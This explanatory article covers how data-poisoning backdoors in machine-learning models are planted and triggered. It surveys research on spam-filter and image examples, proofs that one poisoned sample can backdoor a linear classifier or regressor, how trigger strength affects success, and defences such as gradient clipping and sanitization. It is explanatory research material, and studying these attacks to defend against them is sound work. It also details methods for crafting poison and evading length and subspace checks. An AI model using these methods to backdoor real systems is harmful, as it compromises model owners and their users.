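# How backdoors planted by data poisoning are triggered at test time

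## What a data-poisoning backdoor is and what it means to trigger it

A data-poisoning backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a machine-learning model by tampering with its training data. The model behaves as its owner expects unless an input contains a particular signal, called the trigger, which makes it give an output the attacker chose. The attacker needs access only to some of the training data, not to the model itself, and developers often gather that data from the internet or from outside suppliers they cannot fully check.

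Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, illustrate the attack with a spam filter. Suppose a company trains a filter on messages labeled "spam" or "not spam". An attacker takes some typical spam, adds a small mark to each message, such as an odd special character or an invisible pixel, labels the messages "not spam" and adds them to the training data. The backdoor is planted when the company trains the filter in the usual way and the filter learns to associate the mark with "not spam". Weeks later, the attacker triggers the backdoor by sending a new piece of spam with the same mark, and the filter lets it through. Spam without the mark still goes to the junk folder, so the company's accuracy figures look normal.

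By the second stage, the model no longer changes. Triggering the backdoor means giving the model an input that contains the signal, which the attacker can do as often as they like.

Data poisoning is older than backdoors. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against a system that generated signatures for computer worms. Two groups introduced backdoor poisoning at about the same time in 2017. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) considers a customer who pays a dishonest firm to train a network. One example is a road-sign classifier that mistook stop signs for speed limits when they had a sticker on them. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) assumes a much weaker attacker, who knows neither the model nor the rest of the training data and can only add a few samples.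 About 50 samples were still enough to fool a face-recognition system over 90% of the time.

### A linear classifier, its loss and its gradient

Most of the theory starts with a linear classifier, the simplest model that can carry a backdoor. Each message is represented as a list of numbers x, with one entry for the count of each word and one for the count of the odd character. The classifier has a list f with a weight for each entry, and it computes a score by multiplying each entry by its weight and adding the products: f·x = f₁x₁ + f₂x₂ + … A score of zero or more means "not spam" (label +1), and a negative score means "spam" (label −1). If "lottery" has weight −2 and "meeting" has weight +1, a message containing only those two words, once each, scores −1 and goes to the junk folder.

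Training means choosing f. For that the learner needs a loss, a number that measures how badly a given f does on the training samples. Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, use the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y f·x), where y is the sample's label. It is zero once the score lies on the correct side with at least 1 to spare, and it grows in a straight line as the score gets worse. The learner also pays a penalty for large weights, which goes by the name of regularisation and discourages it from leaning heavily on accidents in the data. Altogether it minimises

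½‖f‖² + C Σ max(0, 1 − y f·x)

where ‖f‖ is the length of f and the constant C fixes how much the data count against the penalty.

The gradient is the list of slopes of this total, one for each weight, and training repeatedly moves f a small step against it to reduce the total. For the hinge loss the gradient is f − C Σ y x, where the sum includes only samples for which y f·x is below 1. (Where y f·x equals 1, the loss has a kink with no single slope, so a subgradient is used instead.) Each step therefore shrinks f a little and adds a little of y x for every sample that the classifier gets wrong or gets right by too small a margin. A poisoned sample enters the sum on the same terms as a clean one, because the formula doesn't depend on where a sample came from.

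Neural networks stack many such weighted sums, with simple non-linear functions in between. The intermediate results are called activations. Training adjusts all the weights by the same downhill steps.

### Notation and the attacker's two goals

A patch function is the rule that turns a clean input into a triggered one. The simplest adds a fixed vector to every input. That vector splits into a direction u, which has length 1, and a strength, and the strength can differ between the two stages. Call it r in the poisoned training samples and s at test time, so that at test time

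patch(x) = x + s u

In the spam example, u points along the entry that counts the odd character. If the attacker puts the character three times into each poisoned message and ten times into the later message, r = 3 and s = 10.

There are good reasons to treat r and s separately, and these reasons can favor opposite choices. Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* that circumstances often limit the trigger at test time, as with the size of a sticker on a stop sign, while the attacker can choose the training strength freely. Chen and colleagues' attacker blends the pattern faintly into the training data, because a person may inspect it, and uses a higher strength at test time.

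The last symbol, ρ, is the fraction of training samples that are poisoned. Fifty poisoned messages among 100,000 give ρ = 0.0005, and the same fifty among a million give ρ = 0.00005. Whether an attack depends on this fraction or on the number of poisoned samples is a separate question.

Papers use different symbols, but here u, r, s and ρ keep the meanings just given. The letter α, for example, is the training strength in Flynn and colleagues, a blending ratio in Chen and colleagues, and the largest share of the data the attacker may alter in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023). In Peinemann and colleagues, the poisoned sample is the vector r u by itself, and the patch adds α times that sample, so s = αr. In neural networks, u is sometimes a direction in one layer's activations rather than in the input. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) computes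 such a direction by subtracting the average activations on clean inputs from the average on triggered ones and scaling the result to length 1.

Let t be the target label, the output the attacker wants ("not spam"). Write h_poi(x) for the label that the model gives after training on the poisoned data and h_cl(x) for the label it would have given after training on clean data. With y as the true label, the attacker has two goals:

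1. Pr[h_poi(patch(x)) = t, given y ≠ t] ≥ 1 − ε, for some small ε
2. Pr[h_poi(x) = y] ≈ Pr[h_cl(x) = y]

The probability in the first line, measured on a test set, is the attack success rate. The left side of the second line is clean accuracy. The success rate counts only inputs whose true label is not the target, a restriction that *BITE* (2022) includes in its definition. Without it, if 60% of the test mail is legitimate and the filter is good, a mark that does nothing would have a success rate of about 60%.

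*Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (Wang, Kundu and colleagues, 2023) combines both goals into one condition. As the training set grows, the poisoned model's expected loss on both clean and triggered inputs must stay within a constant multiple of the clean model's loss on clean inputs. Peinemann and colleagues object that the constant may be very large, so an attack could count as successful even if triggered inputs often failed. For a fixed training set, the objection seems right, and the two separate goals are easier to check.

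In this threat model, the attacker tampers only with the data, and the learner trains honestly. Papers differ on what the attacker knows. Manoj and Blum assume the attacker knows the full distribution of the data and the true labelling rule. In Peinemann and colleagues, the attacker cannot see individual samples but knows a bound on the size of inputs, the number of training samples, and the learning algorithm with its constant C. The attacker's control over labels also varies. Papers such as *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) call an attack dirty-label if the attacker replaces the true label with the target, as in the spam example, and clean-label if the true label stays. A clean-label attacker on the spam filter would put the mark into harmless mail and let the company label it correctly. NIST considers clean-label attacks the more realistic threat, though they typically require more poisoned samples.

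### Neighbouring attacks

An adversarial example is an input with a small, deliberate change that causes a model to make a mistake even though nobody tampered with its training. A spammer who keeps trying misspellings until a message gets past the filter has found one. Gu and colleagues describe such inputs as bugs in non-malicious models. A backdoor attacker creates a weakness instead of searching for an existing one, and knows in advance what will trigger it.

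Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, add that anyone can exploit a natural adversarial example, but only those who hold the secret key can exploit a backdoor. This is true of their construction based on digital signatures, where seeing triggered inputs does not help an outsider make new ones. It is much less true of a trigger that adds the same vector every time. In another of their constructions, the attacker activates the backdoor by adding the key to the input, and they concede that anyone who has seen one triggered input can then trigger any other. The fixed mark in the spam example has the same weakness.

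Other poisoning attacks aim to make a model perform worse overall, which NIST calls availability poisoning. One early attack on spam filters sent spam padded with long runs of words from legitimate mail, until the filter began to block legitimate mail too. The owner of such a filter soon notices, because its ordinary performance figures fall. Targeted poisoning changes the model's answer on a few chosen inputs, but gives the attacker no signal to reuse on new ones.

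Backdoors can also be planted without poisoning data. In *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021) wrote backdoors directly into the weights of trained networks, and their triggers worked at least 96% of the time. They conclude that the aim of planting a backdoor is separate from the method of poisoning. The triggered behaviour can look the same from outside, but the attacker needs access to the model's weights, and there is no need to explain why honest training on a few bad samples would produce a backdoor.

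### Hard cases and the unpoisoned control

By definition, the poisoned samples must cause the triggered input to get the label t, and a high attack success rate does not establish that they do. In *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*, Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022) trained text classifiers with and without poisoned data and gave both versions the same triggered sentences. When the trigger was inserted text, the clean model gave the target label 8.92% of the time on a set of film reviews and the poisoned model 100%, so the poisoning had created a backdoor. Another attack used a writing style as its trigger, recasting the sentences as poetry. On a hate-speech dataset, the poisoned model gave the target label 90.04% of the time, but the clean model did so 88.55% of the time, so poisoning had added only about 1.5 percentage points.

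This was partly because the rewritten sentences no longer resembled anything in the training data, and a model may well misjudge such text even without a backdoor. In other cases, the rewriting had changed the meaning, so the "wrong" label was now correct. For example, if a spammer replaces the sales pitch with a friendly greeting, the filter is right to let the message through. Manoj and Blum therefore require that a patch leave the true label unchanged.

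Some attacks deliberately combine the two mechanisms. In *Poisoning-based Backdoor Attacks for Arbitrary Target Label with Positive Triggers*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) call a trigger positive if it already pushes a clean classifier towards the target label, neutral if it has no effect on that label (such as a checkerboard in the corner of a photograph) and negative if it pushes the classifier away from it. They computed positive triggers for each image and then poisoned the training data with them. They report that these triggers have a low success rate without poisoning and a much higher one with it. The attack is therefore only partly a backdoor, because poisoning accounts for the rise in success rate but not for the triggers' effect on a clean classifier.

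Linear classifiers have a version of the same problem. Since f·(x + s u) = f·x + s f·u, any direction u to which a clean classifier happens to give even a small positive weight will flip its answer if the test strength s is large enough. Comparing the clean and poisoned models is therefore valid only if both are tested on triggered inputs at the same strength.

Shen and colleagues propose reporting the difference between the two success rates. If the clean model already gives the target label 88% of the time, even a perfect backdoor can add only 12 percentage points, so it is safer to report both rates. As another check, Chen and colleagues showed the poisoned model a wrong key, such as a different pair of glasses. This tests whether the model has learned the specific trigger or its predictions have merely become easy to disrupt. It complements the comparison with the clean model but doesn't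 replace it.

The hardest case involves no attacker. Khaddaj and colleagues note that adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make a classifier trained on the unmodified ImageNet collection answer "tennis ball", and that deer antlers have a similar effect on CIFAR-10, a set of small images. They argue that the tennis ball would count as a backdoor by most definitions. It does not count by the causal definition, because the model trained without poison responds in the same way. They also pasted hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet, kept the correct label "cat", and found that a hat then made the model more likely to label pictures of other things "cat". The hat is a planted backdoor, but it works just as the tennis ball does, and only the history of the data distinguishes them. An experimenter who planted the hats can train a second model without them, but the company with the spam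 filter cannot make that comparison because it does not know which messages to leave out.

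## How one poisoned sample gives a linear model a trigger direction

Suppose the odd character in the spam example never occurs in the company's own mail. The entry that counts it is then zero in every clean message, so it is an unused direction, meaning a direction u in which the clean data do not vary. The attacker adds one poisoned sample, x_p = r u, which contains the character r times and nothing else, and labels it "not spam" (+1).

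Write the classifier as f = w + a u, where a is the weight on the character and w holds all the other weights. A clean message scores w·x whatever a is, because it does not contain the character. The poisoned sample scores a r whatever w is, because it contains nothing else. The penalty splits in the same way, since ‖f‖² = ‖w‖² + a². The learner can therefore choose w from the clean messages alone, exactly as it would without the attack, and choose a by minimising

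½a² + C max(0, 1 − a r)

Without the poisoned sample, only the ½a² term would remain, and its minimum is at a = 0. The unpoisoned control, a classifier trained on clean mail, therefore gives the character zero weight, so the trigger has no effect at any strength.

With the poisoned sample, the slope of this expression is a − C r as long as a r is below 1, so raising a lowers the total until a reaches C r. Once a r reaches 1, the hinge loss is zero and any further increase only adds to the penalty. Training therefore stops at whichever limit comes first:

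a = min(C r, 1/r)

With C = 1 and r = 2, the limits are 2 and 0.5, so a = 0.5 and x_p scores 0.5 × 2 = 1. If a new spam message scores −0.8, adding x_p to it by typing the character twice raises its score to +0.2, and the filter lets it through.

Gradient descent reaches this weight quickly. With a step size of 0.1, a goes from 0 to 0.2, then 0.38, then 0.54. At that point the poisoned sample scores more than 1 and stops contributing to the gradient, so the penalty lowers a to 0.49. With smaller steps, a settles at 0.5.

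If the poisoned sample is too short, the penalty keeps the weight too small for the sample to reach a score of 1. For r = 0.5 and C = 1, the weight is again 0.5, but x_p scores only 0.25, and adding it to the same piece of spam raises the score only to −0.55. Once r exceeds 1/√C, x_p always scores exactly 1, because a longer sample needs a smaller weight to reach that score.

Each copy of x_p adds only 1 to a message's score, so spam that scores −3 needs three copies to reach zero, which counts as "not spam". An attacker who knows that no message scores below −B can add B copies every time.

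### A random direction for an attacker who cannot see the data

The worked case depends on knowing a direction that the clean data leave empty. The attacker in Peinemann and colleagues, who first posted their result in August 2025 and revised it in 2026, has no such knowledge. This attacker draws a random vector p, with each of its d entries an independent standard Gaussian number, and uses its direction, u = p/‖p‖. The poisoned sample is again x_p = r u with label +1, and the patch is

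patch(x) = x + B x_p

so the test strength is s = B r.

Clean samples will now have some component along u, and their combined effect may move the weight along u in the wrong direction. To outweigh them without seeing them, the attacker needs an upper bound on that effect. The attacker can get one from the number n of clean samples and the bound R on their length, both of which are known in this setting. The attacker must also know a number B such that the poisoned model's scores on clean inputs lie between −B and B.

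For this classifier, B can be calculated from n, R and C. The all-zero classifier has a total loss of C(n + 1), and the trained classifier's loss is no higher, so ½‖f‖² is at most C(n + 1). Every clean input therefore scores between −R√(2C(n + 1)) and R√(2C(n + 1)). With C = 1, R = 1 and a thousand clean samples, B = 45 is always safe, though an attacker who knows typical scores could use a much smaller value.

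The random draw helps because two directions in a space with many dimensions are usually almost perpendicular. The cosine of the angle between them measures this, with 0 for perpendicular and ±1 for parallel. For a uniformly random direction and any fixed vector, *Asymptotic Optimality of the High-Dimensional Gaussian Mechanism and Improved Low-Dimensional Mechanisms* (2026), a work on data privacy that needs the same quantity, gives the exact density of the cosine c:

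Γ(d/2) / (√π Γ((d−1)/2)) · (1 − c²)^((d−3)/2)

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. As d grows, the power of (1 − c²) concentrates the density around c = 0, and a typical cosine has magnitude about 1/√d. For a 28 by 28 pixel image, d = 784 and 1/√d is about 0.036.

The attacker needs every clean sample to be nearly perpendicular to u, so Peinemann and colleagues bound the probability that every sample's cosine with u is below a threshold τ in absolute value. If q is the probability for one sample, the probability for n samples is at least qⁿ. The n events are not independent, because they all involve the same random direction, so their probabilities can't simply be multiplied. Peinemann and colleagues therefore fix the direction first. The clean samples are independent of one another, so the probability for that direction is an n-th power. They then average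 over directions. Because the n-th power is a convex function, the average of the powers is at least the power of the average (Jensen's inequality).

### The proof

Suppose that, after the draw, every clean sample's cosine with u is less than τ in absolute value. No clean sample is longer than R and x_p has length r, so each dot product x_i·x_p is at most τRr in absolute value.

Now suppose that the trained classifier gives the poisoned sample a score below 1. The aim is to show that such a classifier cannot be optimal. At an optimum of this loss, zero must be one of the subgradients. The poisoned sample still has a positive hinge loss, so it contributes −C x_p to every subgradient g. The product of g with x_p is therefore

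g·x_p = f·x_p − C Σ y_i x_i·x_p − C r²

where the sum includes the clean samples that still have a positive loss. (A sample exactly on the kink enters with a weight between 0 and 1, which the bound below also covers.)

The term f·x_p is below 1 by assumption. The sum has at most n terms, each at most τ R r in size, and in the worst case all of them count against the attacker. Hence

g·x_p < 1 + C n τ R r − C r²

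The last term grows with the square of r and the middle one only in proportion to r, so a long enough poisoned sample makes the right side negative. Solving the quadratic gives the length that suffices:

r > ½ (nτR + √(n²τ²R² + 4/C))

For such an r, every subgradient has a negative inner product with x_p. None is therefore zero, and moving f slightly further along x_p would lower the loss, which contradicts the optimality of f. The trained classifier must therefore give x_p a score of at least 1.

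Triggering takes one more line. For any clean input x,

f·(x + B x_p) = f·x + B f·x_p ≥ −B + B = 0

and the classifier answers +1. Chance enters only through the draw of the direction. Once that has gone well, the patch works on every input whose score is at least −B, and the input's own angle to u does not matter.

If u is an unused direction, all the products x_i·x_p are zero. Setting τ = 0 reduces the condition to r > 1/√C, the same changeover point as in the worked case. The result also applies to software such as LIBLINEAR, which solves the "dual" form of the problem, because both forms have the same optimal classifier.

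### How long the poisoned sample has to be

For a thousand clean samples in 784 dimensions and a 1% chance of failure, qⁿ must be 0.99. Each sample can then have only about a one in 100,000 chance of exceeding the threshold, and the density above gives τ ≈ 0.157. The poisoned sample must be nτ times as long as the longest clean one, or about 157 times. The patch is B times as long as the poisoned sample.

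The required length increases with the size of the training set. For 50,000 samples in 3,072 dimensions, the size of the CIFAR-10 image collection, τ falls to about 0.094 but nτ rises to about 4,700. Low dimension also increases the required length. Spambase, a public collection of spam and ordinary mail, has only 57 attributes. With 2,000 training messages, τ is about 0.56, so the theorem requires a length of more than 1,100 R.

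These lengths come from a worst case in which every clean sample has the full length R, lies at the least favourable permitted angle and pushes against the attacker at the same time. In the 784-dimensional example, if all thousand samples instead pointed the same way, their sum would have length 1,000 R, and its component along a random direction would typically be 1/28 of that, or about 36 R. If the samples pointed in unrelated directions, their pushes would mostly cancel, leaving about 1.1 R. Samples that the classifier already gets right with a margin to spare exert no push.

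An exact calculation in a simpler setting also suggests that the theorem overstates how fast the required length grows. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) studies a linear classifier trained with squared loss on two Gaussian clouds of data, where the attacker shifts a fraction of one cloud by the trigger and flips the labels of the shifted points. The classifier's weight along the trigger grows with the fraction times the trigger's strength. Adding the trigger to a test input multiplies that weight by the strength again, so success depends on the fraction times the square of the strength, and an attacker with a hundredth of the poison needs a trigger ten times as strong.

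For one poisoned sample among n, this would mean a length that grows with √n. If the training set grows from 1,000 to 100,000 samples in 784 dimensions, this length grows by a factor of 10, whereas the theorem's requirement grows by a factor of about 120. The comparison is rough because Seddik and Seddik assume unlimited data with a fixed poisoned fraction, which doesn't fit the case of a single poisoned sample. They also use the same strength in training and at test time.

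### Experiments with linear classifiers

In experiments, the attack needed far less length than the theorem requires. Peinemann and colleagues trained scikit-learn's standard linear classifiers with C = 1, each with one poisoned sample in the training data. The datasets included Spambase and Phishing; Phishing has about 5,000 training websites described by 30 attributes. Across ten random splits into training and test data, every patched test input received the attacker's label.

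On Spambase, the poisoned sample and the patch were both no longer than R, the length of the longest clean message, whereas the length in the guarantee is 1,100 times R. The paper leaves closing this gap to future work. Staying within R is a fairly weak standard, though, because a single unusually long email can make R large, and a sample shorter than R can still point in a direction that no normal message does.

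The first version of the paper gives more detail on the comparison with a clean model, from an earlier set of experiments over five random splits. In those experiments, the attack used the direction in which the data varied least, rather than a random one. This direction was found with principal component analysis, which ranks directions by variance. The poisoned samples had length 10.

| Dataset | Variance along the trigger | Clean model: patched inputs given the target label | Poisoned model: same |
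|---|---|---|---|
| Spambase | 0.0004 | 18.33% (± 36.65) | 100% |
| Phishing | 0.03 | 0.02% (± 0.05) | 100% |

On Phishing, the poison accounts for nearly all of the effect. The Spambase figure is odd because its standard deviation is twice its mean. Four splits at zero and one at about 92% would produce exactly these numbers. If so, the clean classifier in the fifth split had, by chance, a positive weight along the trigger direction, which a strong patch can exploit even without poisoning. This is more likely along a direction with little variance, because the clean data barely constrain the weight there.

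Computing the direction of least variance also requires access to the data, or to similar data, which the attacker in the theorem does not have. The 2026 version describes its attack as using a random direction, which fits the claimed threat model better.

### Regression: hitting an exact value

A linear regressor outputs the score itself, for example a predicted age, instead of converting it into one of two labels. This makes the attacker's task harder, because the patched input has to produce a particular score. With a classifier, the attacker can overshoot, since scores of 0.2 and 20 both give the label "not spam".

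With squared loss, a sample's pull on the weights fades as the prediction nears the label, whereas with hinge loss it stays constant until the sample's score reaches 1. In an unused direction, the learner minimises ½a² + ½C(B − a r)², where B is the label of the poisoned sample and the top of the output range. The solution is a = C B r/(1 + C r²). With C = B = 1, x_p scores 0.8 when r = 2 and 0.99 when r = 10. Even for a very long sample, the penalty ½a² keeps the score slightly below B.

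The second linear theorem in Peinemann and colleagues therefore allows a shortfall φ and asks for a length that guarantees f·x_p ≥ B − φ:

r > (1/(Cφ)) · (C B n τ R + √(C²B²n²τ²R² + Cφ(B − φ)))

For large n this is close to 2BnτR/φ. With the same thousand samples in 784 dimensions, B = 1 and φ = 0.1, the poisoned sample has to be about 3,100 times as long as the longest clean one.

The proof of this bound is the same argument by contradiction. The trigger is different, because the number of copies of x_p now depends on the input:

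α = (B − f·x) / (f·x_p)

Suppose the model predicts f·x = 0.3 for an input x, the target is 1, and f·x_p = 0.8. Adding 0.7/0.8 = 0.875 times x_p to the input raises the prediction to exactly 1. The attacker needs f·x and f·x_p from the trained model to calculate this multiple, so the theorem for regression assumes query access, meaning that the attacker can submit inputs and read the predictions.

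Peinemann and colleagues tested how much this access matters on two datasets of about 2,000 training samples each. Parkinsons concerns the motor impairment of patients as judged from voice recordings, and Abalone the age of shellfish as judged from physical measurements. They compared three attackers:

- one who could query the model on the poisoned sample and on every test input;
- one who had a single query, spent it on the poisoned sample, and used each test input's true label in place of the model's prediction;
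- one who had no queries and used only labels, including the label of the poisoned sample in place of its score.

The attack became less accurate as the attacker knew less. A longer poisoned sample did less damage because its score moved closer to its label. The damage was also smaller when the model was better, because its predictions were closer to the true labels.

The formula for α shows how large the remaining error should be when the attacker uses the true label y instead of the prediction f·x. If the model fits x_p to its label B almost exactly, the patched prediction is f·x + (B − y), which misses the target B by f·x − y, the model's ordinary error on the same input. An attacker who cannot query the model is therefore about as accurate as the model itself. In the first version of the paper, the poisoned regressor for Parkinsons had a mean squared error of 0.166 on clean test data,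 hardly better than the 0.202 from always predicting the average, so using labels in place of predictions would be imprecise there. With full knowledge of the predictions, the attack's mean squared error on that dataset was 0.000, compared with 3.852 when the clean model received patched inputs.

### An attacker who knows all the training data

An attacker who knows every clean sample can exactly cancel their combined influence on training instead of having to outweigh it. *The poison of dimensionality* (Hoang, 2024) proves that one poisoned sample can then make linear regression return any model the attacker chooses.

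For a model f, a sample (x, y) contributes the gradient (f·x − y)x to the squared loss. An attacker can produce any gradient g by submitting x = g with the label y = f·g − 1, which makes the bracket equal to 1. The attacker picks a target model, adds up the gradients of all the clean samples at that model, and submits a sample whose gradient is minus that sum. The total gradient at the target model is then zero, and because the loss is convex, the target model minimizes it.

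Suppose the clean data has two samples, x = (1, 0) and x = (0, 1), both with label 1. A linear model with weights (1, 1) fits them perfectly, but the attacker wants weights (1, 3). At (1, 3), the first sample has gradient (0, 0) and the second has (0, 2). To cancel these, the attacker adds a sample with gradient (0, −2), using x = (0, −2) with label −7. Least squares on all three samples then returns (1, 3).

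To plant a backdoor this way, the attacker would set the target to the clean model plus a weight a along a trigger direction u. This gives exact control over a and the rest of the model. However, the poisoned sample then depends on the sum of all the clean gradients, so if the company adds another thousand messages after the attacker calculates it, training will no longer produce the target model. The attack by Peinemann and colleagues requires only an inequality to hold, for which an upper bound on the clean samples' push is enough, but the attacker gives up precise control of the model.

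Hoang also states the result for logistic regression, but the formula printed for that case does not always produce the required gradient, so the argument here proves the result only for the linear case.

The idea goes back to work on training shared across many computers. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) showed that if each machine proposes an update and the system takes any fixed weighted sum of the proposals, a single faulty or malicious machine can defeat it. An attacker who controls one machine and knows the other proposals can choose that machine's proposal to produce any sum. In Hoang's attack, the poisoned sample takes the place of the malicious machine.

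One defence is to clip each sample's gradient, limiting its length before averaging. Clipping removes most of the advantage of a random-direction poison 157 times as long as any clean sample. It helps much less when the poison lies along a direction the clean samples don't use, because only the penalty counteracts the poison there. Hoang also proves that with enough poisoned samples and enough dimensions, attackers regain full control over the model despite clipping.

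### Detection and limits on the inputs

Peinemann and colleagues say that they do not study whether anyone would notice the poisoned sample. At the lengths in the theorem, someone surely would notice it, because sorting the training data by length puts a sample of length 157 R at the top.

A poisoned sample can be much shorter if it uses a direction that the clean data don't, but that direction can also expose it. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) describes a defence that assumes clean data lie in a low-dimensional subspace and scores each sample by its distance from that subspace. If the defender knows the right subspace, every clean sample scores zero and the poisoned one scores r.

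In practice the defender may have to estimate the subspace from data that already contain the poison, and a very long poisoned sample can distort the estimate. The squared lengths of a thousand clean samples add up to at most 1,000 R², while a single sample of length 157 R contributes more than 24,000 R². The trigger would then come out as the most important direction in the data, and the poisoned sample would get a score near zero. A simple length check would still catch this sample, and a shorter one would distort the estimate less, so each check partly makes up for the other's weakness. Peinemann and colleagues suggest that text and video have so many plausible directions of variation that a random one among them could pass as normal, but they leave this to future work.

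Some systems could not accept the poisoned sample, because about half the entries of a random Gaussian direction are negative, and pixel brightnesses and word counts cannot be. The sample can also be too long. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, the longest possible 784-pixel image is all white and has length 28. A poisoned sample of length 157 R would fit only if every clean image were shorter than 0.18, and even a black image with one pixel at a fifth of full brightness is longer than that. The theorem better suits systems that accept lists of arbitrary numbers, such as rescaled measurements.

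The patch adds B copies of the poisoned sample, so it needs a larger permitted range than the sample does. Along an unused direction u, the sample needs a length of at least 1/√C, so the permitted range must extend to at least B/√C for the patch to fit. With C = 1, one pixel that is black in every clean image has a range of 1, which is enough only if no input scores below −1. Nine such pixels, lit together, have a range of 3. The attacker can train with each pixel at a third of full brightness and trigger the backdoor with all nine fully lit, which shifts the score by 3.

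Hoang makes the same point about the attack with full knowledge. Once the allowed inputs have a maximum size, one sample can no longer produce every gradient, so it no longer guarantees the attacker arbitrary control. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (Suya, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar dependence for attacks meant to raise a linear model's overall error. On Gaussian data, such models can resist poisoning without any defence if the classes are well separated and vary little, and the set of permissible poisoning points is small. Class separation offers less protection against a backdoor, because the trigger can use a direction that the clean classes do not need, but the size of the permitted set still limits both the poisoned sample and the patch.

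## How the trigger's strength and direction decide whether it works

Wang and colleagues find in both theory and experiments that longer triggers make a backdoor more effective, but Flynn and colleagues find that the attack success rate peaks at a certain training strength and then falls. The results are compatible because the two groups vary different things. Wang and colleagues use the same vector in training and at test time, so the training strength r and the test-time strength s grow together. Flynn and colleagues increase r while s stays the same.

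### Changing the training strength alone

The linear classifier with a single poisoned sample is enough to show both effects. Training gives it a weight of a = min(C r, 1/r) on an unused trigger direction, and a test vector of length s then moves the score by a s. With C = 1:

| Training strength r | Weight a | Shift when s = 1 | Shift when s = r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
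| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |

Suppose a spam message scores −0.8. If s = 1, the trigger gets it through the filter only when r is between 0.8 and 1.25. If s = r, any r above about 0.9 works, and making the trigger longer never weakens it.

Above r = 1, the poisoned sample still scores 1, but each unit of trigger moves the score less. An attacker whose test trigger is limited therefore does best with a moderate training strength. The best value here is 1/√C for any s, so training with the exact trigger used at test time is not generally best.

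In a linear model, a stronger trigger at test time always moves the score further. This helps attackers who train with a faint trigger and amplify it later.

### The peak in high-dimensional data

Flynn and colleagues prove that the peak also exists when there are many poisoned samples and the clean data vary in every direction. Their clean data come from two equally likely Gaussian classes, labelled +1 and −1, with means μ and −μ. Both classes have the same covariance matrix V, which describes how much the inputs vary in each direction. The attacker takes samples from class −1 that make up a fraction ρ of the training set, adds the trigger r u to each and changes its label to +1. The learner minimises the average loss plus (λ/2)‖f‖², a penalty on the weights f that grows with λ.

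The theory assumes that the number of dimensions d grows in proportion to the number of samples n. Classical statistics usually keeps d fixed as n grows, so the random error in the learned weights vanishes. With images, d is often in the thousands and that error stays large. The theory also assumes that the trigger is almost perpendicular to μ, and remains so after any number of multiplications by V. A random direction nearly always satisfies this, and a small patch in the corner of an image should come close.

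For squared loss, the average weight along the trigger has a simple form, up to an error that vanishes as the data grow:

a(r) = A r / (B + D r²)

A = τρg (1 + 2τ(1 − ρ)m)
B = 1 + τm
D = τρg (1 + τ(1 − ρ)m)

The number m = μ·(λI + τV)⁻¹μ, where I is the identity matrix, measures how clearly the clean data separate the classes. The number g = u·(λI + τV)⁻¹u measures how freely the learner can put weight on the trigger direction. The factor τ lies between 0 and 1 and depends on λ, V and the ratio d/n, but not on r.

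The numerator grows in proportion to r because longer triggers make the trigger coordinate more predictive of the label. The r² in the denominator comes from the poisoned samples' squared component along u. For small r, the weight rises as A r/B. It peaks at r = √(B/D) and then falls towards zero as A/(D r).

The large-r behaviour has the same cause as in the one-sample case. Squared loss pulls the score of each poisoned sample towards its label, 1. An average sample from class −1 scores −b before the attacker adds the trigger, where b = f·μ, so the trigger must add 1 + b to the score. For a trigger of length r, the classifier needs a weight of about (1 + b)/r in the trigger's direction.

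The attack success rate for a test vector of length s is

Φ((s a − b)/σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian number falls below z, and σ is the standard deviation of the scores. With s fixed, the weight a eventually falls while b rises towards the value it would have without interference from the poison, so success has to decline. With s = r, the average score of a triggered input simplifies to

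(D r² − τ(1 − 2ρ)m) / (B + D r²)

which rises steadily with r and approaches 1. Flynn and colleagues' own formulas therefore also yield Wang and colleagues' result that longer triggers work better.

One of the synthetic settings in the paper shows the size of the effect. It has 300 dimensions, 5,000 samples, a fifth of them poisoned, and λ = 0.5; the class means lie one unit from the origin. If the clean data have a variance of 0.2 along the trigger, the formulas give these average scores for triggered inputs:

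| Training strength r | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test strength s = 1 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.02 | −0.09 |
| Test strength s = r | 0.07 | 0.43 | 0.77 | 0.93 |

At r = 8 and s = 1, the average is negative, so most triggered inputs keep their original label. But the same model would misclassify most inputs with the full training trigger.

### Other losses

Classifiers are usually trained with logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−y f·x)). This loss never reaches zero, so a poisoned sample keeps affecting the weights even after the model classifies it correctly. But the effect shrinks exponentially as the score rises, and Flynn and colleagues prove that the weight on the trigger falls at least as fast as a constant times (log r)/r.

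A rough calculation for an unused direction shows where the logarithm comes from. If the poisoned samples contain only the trigger, the penalty and the pull balance when

λ a = ρ r / (1 + e^(a r))

Multiplying both sides by r shows that the score of a poisoned sample, a r, grows roughly as 2 log r for large r. The full training trigger therefore keeps getting slightly stronger as r grows, but a fixed test vector gets only s/r of that score.

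The weight can decay more slowly if the loss flattens more gradually. Suppose the loss's slope at a score M shrinks like 1/M^(1+ε) for some positive ε. The score on the poisoned samples is then at most of order r²/M^(1+ε), because r enters once through the pull on the weights and again when the weight multiplies the trigger. Setting M equal to this bound gives M of order r^(2/(2+ε)), and dividing by r gives a weight of order r^(−ε/(2+ε)). For ε = 1, the weight is of order r^(−1/3), so a training trigger eight times as long might only halve it.

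### Experiments with a fixed test trigger

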